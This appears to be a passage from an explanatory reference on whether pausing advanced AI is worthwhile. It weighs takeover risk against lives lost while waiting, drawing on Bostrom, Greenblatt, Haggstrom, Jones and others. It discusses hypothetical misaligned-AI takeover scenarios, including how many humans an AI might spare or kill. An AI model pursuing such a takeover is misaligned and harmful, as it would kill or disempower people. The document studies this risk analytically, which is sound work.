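where *p* now covers every catastrophe that launching advanced AI might cause. If *f* is 0.5 and *e* is 20 per cent, the effective fraction is 0.4. Pandemics made with the help of AIs already in use still belong in the background risk.

This gives even someone who puts *f* at exactly 1 a long-term reason to pause, but only for a short time. If *e* is 5 per cent and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a pause that halves a 20 per cent risk is worthwhile for up to about five years.

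The share of AI catastrophes that leave no successor, *e*, matters most to people who doubt that changes in control would last. Suppose *s* is 1 per cent for a change in control, while extinction is permanent. If *f* is 0.15 and *e* is 5 per cent, preventing an average AI catastrophe gains 0.058 of the future's value, and 86 per cent of that gain comes from preventing the catastrophes with no successor.

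An *e* of 5 per cent may be too high. In a reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. If AI catastrophes are 20 per cent likely over the same period, *e* is below 5 per cent even if AI causes every such event. Another commenter asked whether MacAskill's estimate allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) or for technologies not yet invented.

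His figure is low partly because he expects another civilisation to replace ours. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would rebuild civilisation while Earth was still habitable. If none did, there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than if nothing replaced us.

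On these guesses, a pandemic that killed every human would leave about three-quarters of the future's value. That is far more than a takeover with an *f* of 0.15 would leave, because after a takeover the AIs would already be using the stars that another species or the aliens might have settled. For someone who accepts these guesses, catastrophes without an AI successor raise the effective fraction instead of lowering it, which weakens the long-term case for a pause.

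## What changes when the people alive today are counted?

For someone who cares only about people who already exist, it makes no difference what an AI civilisation would do with distant galaxies. The retained fraction *f* drops out of the calculation. A pause then trades the lives that aligned AI would have saved in the meantime for a lower chance of a takeover that kills people living now. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own, except where the text names a source.)

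### What waiting costs

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If aligned AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would result in the deaths of 7.6 per cent of the people alive today. The yearly number will probably rise as the population ages. If it averaged 68 million over the pause, the share would be 8.3 per cent.

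If a takeover would kill everyone, a ten-year pause has to cut the risk of a takeover by about eight percentage points to break even. Barnett's example of a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one point falls far short. On average, that delay would save 82 million people from a takeover but lose at least 620 million to disease and old age.

A ten-year pause would delay cures for ageing by ten years even if aligned AI needed another decade after its launch to develop and test them. The loss would be smaller if existing AI systems made good progress against disease during the pause. It is also slightly smaller because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in a takeover anyway. With a 20 per cent risk of takeover, this lowers the required cut from 7.6 points to 6.6.

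But a takeover might not kill everyone. Let *g* be the share of present people who would survive one and enjoy the same benefits as under aligned AI. Preventing a takeover then saves only 1 − *g* of them, so *g* plays the same role as *f* in the long-term calculation. If *g* is one half, the cut in takeover risk needed to justify a ten-year pause doubles to between 15 and 17 percentage points. If the risk is 20 per cent and *g* is above 0.62, even a ten-year pause that solves alignment completely is not worthwhile.

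### Who would survive a takeover?

In the Redwood Research notes on deaths from AI takeover, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average and cause human extinction in about a quarter of cases. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because keeping people alive would take an AI almost no resources. If an AI didn't care about people at all, filling the Earth with factories would kill everyone as a side effect. But sparing them would probably slow its expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So a very slight motive to spare people would be enough. The AI might care a little about human survival itself, or it might expect someone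 else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing people. He puts the chance that such a motive exists and is enough at around 70 per cent.

A slight preference would do less to protect people during the takeover itself, because killing many of them might make the takeover more likely to succeed, especially if the AI isn't powerful enough to win easily. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, if industrial expansion hadn't already caused extinction. One reader shared much of his reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

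Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent shouldn't change anyone's actions much. That is right for someone whose main concern is the long-term future. For someone who counts only present people and expects survivors to flourish, the higher death toll lowers the cut needed to justify a ten-year pause from about 30 points to about 8.

But survivors may not flourish. An AI with only a slight interest in people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or upload their minds to computers because that takes even fewer resources. Whoever rewarded it for keeping humans alive might not have asked for anything more. Suppose half of humanity survives but lives only an ordinary lifespan, about 40 more years on average instead of the 1,400 that aligned AI would have given them. Then *g* is only about 0.014, and the required cut is almost the same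 as if everyone had died. *g* could even be negative, since Greenblatt allows that some survivors might be worse off than dead.

An estimate of how many people would survive a takeover is of little use without an estimate of what their lives would be like. A powerful AI could presumably give them excellent medicine very easily, but it could also easily leave them without it.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

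The 1,400-year figure comes from Bostrom's 2026 paper, the most detailed attempt to work out when people alive today should want superintelligence. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If medicine kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.

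Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. If a failed launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance of failure. That holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent. It depends heavily on medicine defeating ageing, though. If superintelligence only raised the average from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

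He adds that the tolerable risk of misalignment could be as high as 100 per cent, because some people might survive it. In his model, this holds only if the survivors share in the benefits. A takeover that spared 3 per cent of people and gave each of them 1,400 years would be better than never launching, because the average across everyone would be 42 years. A takeover that spared half of people but left them with ordinary lives would be no better than never launching.

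Almost nobody is choosing between now and never, so most of the paper is about timing. The model has the same structure as Binder's, with each person's chance of dying in place of the background risk to civilisation. If *m* is the yearly chance of dying before a launch, *m*′ the chance after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

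(*m* − *m*′) / (*m* + *r*)

The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most entries are an immediate launch or a wait of less than ten years. When Bostrom discounts later years of life by 3 per cent a year, the waits lengthen, because the extra centuries count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting shortens the waits, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. He would rather move quickly until the first superintelligent systems are ready, then pause for months or a few years to make use of the burst of safety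 research he expects at that point.

The waits in the table are too short because Bostrom sets the death rate *m* at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. His own count of daily deaths implies only 0.76 per cent a year. Most people die old, so far fewer will die in the next decade than a constant rate of 2.5 per cent would suggest.

If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, one more year of research lowers it by two percentage points, which adds 28 years to the average life. At Bostrom's death rate, the deaths during that year also subtract about 28 years per person, so there is almost no reason to wait. At the actual rate, they subtract between eight and nine years, and the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. The difference is smaller in his fuller models. With the 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as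 good after the launch, the best wait rises from zero to about two and a half years.

People alive today also differ in how much they would lose by waiting. Someone with a 5 per cent yearly chance of dying should want an immediate launch at a 20 per cent risk, while a healthy twenty-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to prefer an earlier date, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours a shorter wait. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would favour a longer one. If it cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, he thinks waiting 50 years might make sense, since most people could expect to live to see the launch.

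### Is this the right group to count?

Bostrom says the work on future generations that he put off "might never get done". Several critics think leaving future generations out makes the paper misleading. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that anyone who objects to the recklessness of the conclusions will be told that they follow from only one perspective, while policymakers may act on them anyway. Haggstrom says Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first.

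Haggstrom, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, also doubts that the model captures what existing people want. It measures the length and quality of their lives, but many people care about future generations and wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he objects that the paper doesn't mention consent.

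Readers made similar complaints when Bostrom posted the paper on a forum. One compared a view that ignores future people to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind whom they kill to reach their goal. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, and other readers said that a patient's own wishes matter in surgery and that many people want their children to flourish and the world to continue.

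Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out what each part implies separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His earlier papers took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave, and he asked whether critics would condemn those too. He argues in the paper that people who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by people who want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

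This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. It is a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which the paper's conclusion presents as the right way to think about superintelligence in general. A death in surgery doesn't prevent other people's descendants from existing, as human extinction caused by superintelligence would.

Even a modest concern for the future can change the result a lot. One reader modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With Bostrom's death rate and a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this change extends the wait from eight months to about 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

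Another reader pointed to a footnote that lets the chance of failure represent the share of people who die. The model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Although most people would find the second option monstrous, anyone who cares about the long-term future should prefer it, because it would leave about 250 million survivors to continue humanity.

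The threshold barely depends on the 1,400-year figure. In the same example, it rises from 18.6 per cent to only 19.2 per cent if people become immortal. The complaint that the figure is arbitrary, and that a million years would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case, was therefore less persuasive.

### Risking extinction for growth

Economists have approached some of the same questions by asking how much danger people should accept in return for getting richer. *The AI Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) models when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes a version in which AI brings very rapid growth and a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the world. Jones found that people with logarithmic utility, who gain equally from every doubling of their consumption, would accept a one-in-three chance of killing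 everyone in return for a 50-fold increase in consumption.

In Jones's example, another year of AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth more than ten times what people consume in a year. With logarithmic utility and 10 per cent growth, this multiple takes about 40 years to rise from six to ten. If utility is more curved, extra consumption soon adds very little, so people have more to lose and less to gain. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1), the multiple reaches ten in under five years, and the total risk people accept is about 4 per cent.

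*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends this work to several ways an AI takeover might go wrong. In the simplest scenario, misaligned AI causes immediate extinction and aligned AI raises growth from 1.75 per cent a year to between 5 and 40 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable chance of extinction ranges from about 5 per cent to 91 per cent, depending on growth and how much people discount the future. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the acceptable chance never exceeds about 1 in 75,000.

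The second result depends on how well off people already are, as well as on the curvature of utility. When the coefficient is 2, utility has a ceiling. The figures in the paper fit a world where people already consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing, which puts them so close to the ceiling that no amount of wealth could add much. In Jones's example, the coefficient is the same but people start at six-sevenths of the ceiling, so they might accept a one-off risk of up to 14 per cent.

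Longer lives matter more than greater wealth here. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones found that people would tolerate far more risk if AI also lowered death rates. Someone with all the consumption they could want still gains from living another thousand years. Each extra year may be worth less than the one before, but estimates from health economics suggest that this decline is slow. With the middle value Bostrom uses, the 97 per cent limit falls only to about 93 per cent.

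Someone who cares only about present people could accept a high risk rather than give up AI, and oppose a ten-year pause, but still want a huge increase in safety research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

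### Counting everyone equally

Most people care about both present and future people, and the simplest way to combine them is to give every life the same weight. Suppose an aligned future would contain 10²³ lives. A takeover then loses (1 − *f*) × 10²³ future lives and at most 8.2 billion present ones. The present lives are the greater loss only if *f* is within about 10⁻¹³ (one part in ten trillion) of 1.

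The result is similar for Barnett's ten-year delay, which lowers the risk of a takeover by one percentage point. It would result in a net loss of about 540 million present lives, after counting those it saves from a takeover, and a gain of 10²¹ × (1 − *f*) future lives. The gain is larger than the loss unless *f* is within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. If a takeover would destroy just a millionth of the future's value, the gain is about two million times the loss.

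Even if *f* is exactly 1, the far future still outweighs present people, but it now counts against the pause. At Bostrom's rate, the galaxies lost during a ten-year pause would have held 10¹⁵ lives, over a million times the number of present people who would die in the same period.

Doubts about whether the effects would last don't change the result much either. Even if preventing a takeover had only a one-in-a-billion chance of making a permanent difference, the expected number of future lives that depend on it would still be 10¹⁴ at *f* = 0.

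The interests of people alive today settle the matter only if we reason in one of three ways. The first is to treat the far future as exactly neutral, as Barnett comes close to doing, and also leave out the lost galaxies. The second is to discount the future heavily. If the population stayed at ten billion and each person lived a century, a discount rate of 1 per cent a year would reduce all future lives to the equivalent of about ten billion, roughly as many as are alive now. The third is to give present people a weight that doesn't depend on how few of them there are.

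### Giving present people a separate weight

Many people probably hold some version of the last view. They feel they owe something to those around them, and that no number of possible people, however large, can cancel that obligation. Bostrom suggests something similar when he describes the person-affecting view as one caucus in a moral parliament.

To see what this implies, score each group's prospects on a scale where aligned AI is worth 1. Give present people a weight of *w* and the long-term future a weight of 1 − *w*. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than

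[*wmP* + (1 − *w*)*bV*] / [*w*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *m* is the yearly death rate, *b* is the background risk, and *P* and *V* are the expected values of a launch for present people and for the long-term future. The table uses a death rate of 0.76 per cent, a background risk of 0.1 per cent and a misalignment risk of 20 per cent. It sets *g* at 0.25, which assumes that half of humanity would survive a takeover and half of the survivors would share in the benefits. The entries are in percentage points a year.

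| Retained fraction *f* | Future only (*w* = 0) | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | Present people only (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 1 | never worthwhile | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

*f* matters less as present people get more weight. Raising *f* from 0 to 1 multiplies the required rate by about 2.5 if the weights are equal, but rules out waiting if present people get no weight.

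Concern for present people can also favor a pause. If *f* is near 1, the long-term future offers little or no reason to prevent a takeover, and the main reason to wait is that a takeover could kill people alive today. At an *f* of about 0.9, the interests of present and future people call for nearly the same rate, so their relative weight hardly matters.

Barnett accepts a one-year pause for ten points, which passes this test in every case except where *w* is 0 and *f* is 1. He rejects a ten-year pause for one point, or 0.1 points a year, which fails in every case except where *w* and *f* are both 0. Someone who disagrees with him about the value of an AI civilisation could therefore accept both judgments if they give present people at least a tenth of the weight.

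The second judgment does depend on the background risk. If that risk is 0.01 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent, waiting endangers the long-term future much less. At *f* = 0, a ten-year delay that gains one point is then worthwhile for anyone who gives present people less than about 14 per cent of the weight.

Neither example is close to what most supporters of a pause expect it to achieve. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, someone who weighs the two groups equally should wait about 14 years at an *f* of 0, 11 years at 0.5 and six years at 1. Someone who cares only about present people should wait between seven and eight years, whatever the value of *f*.
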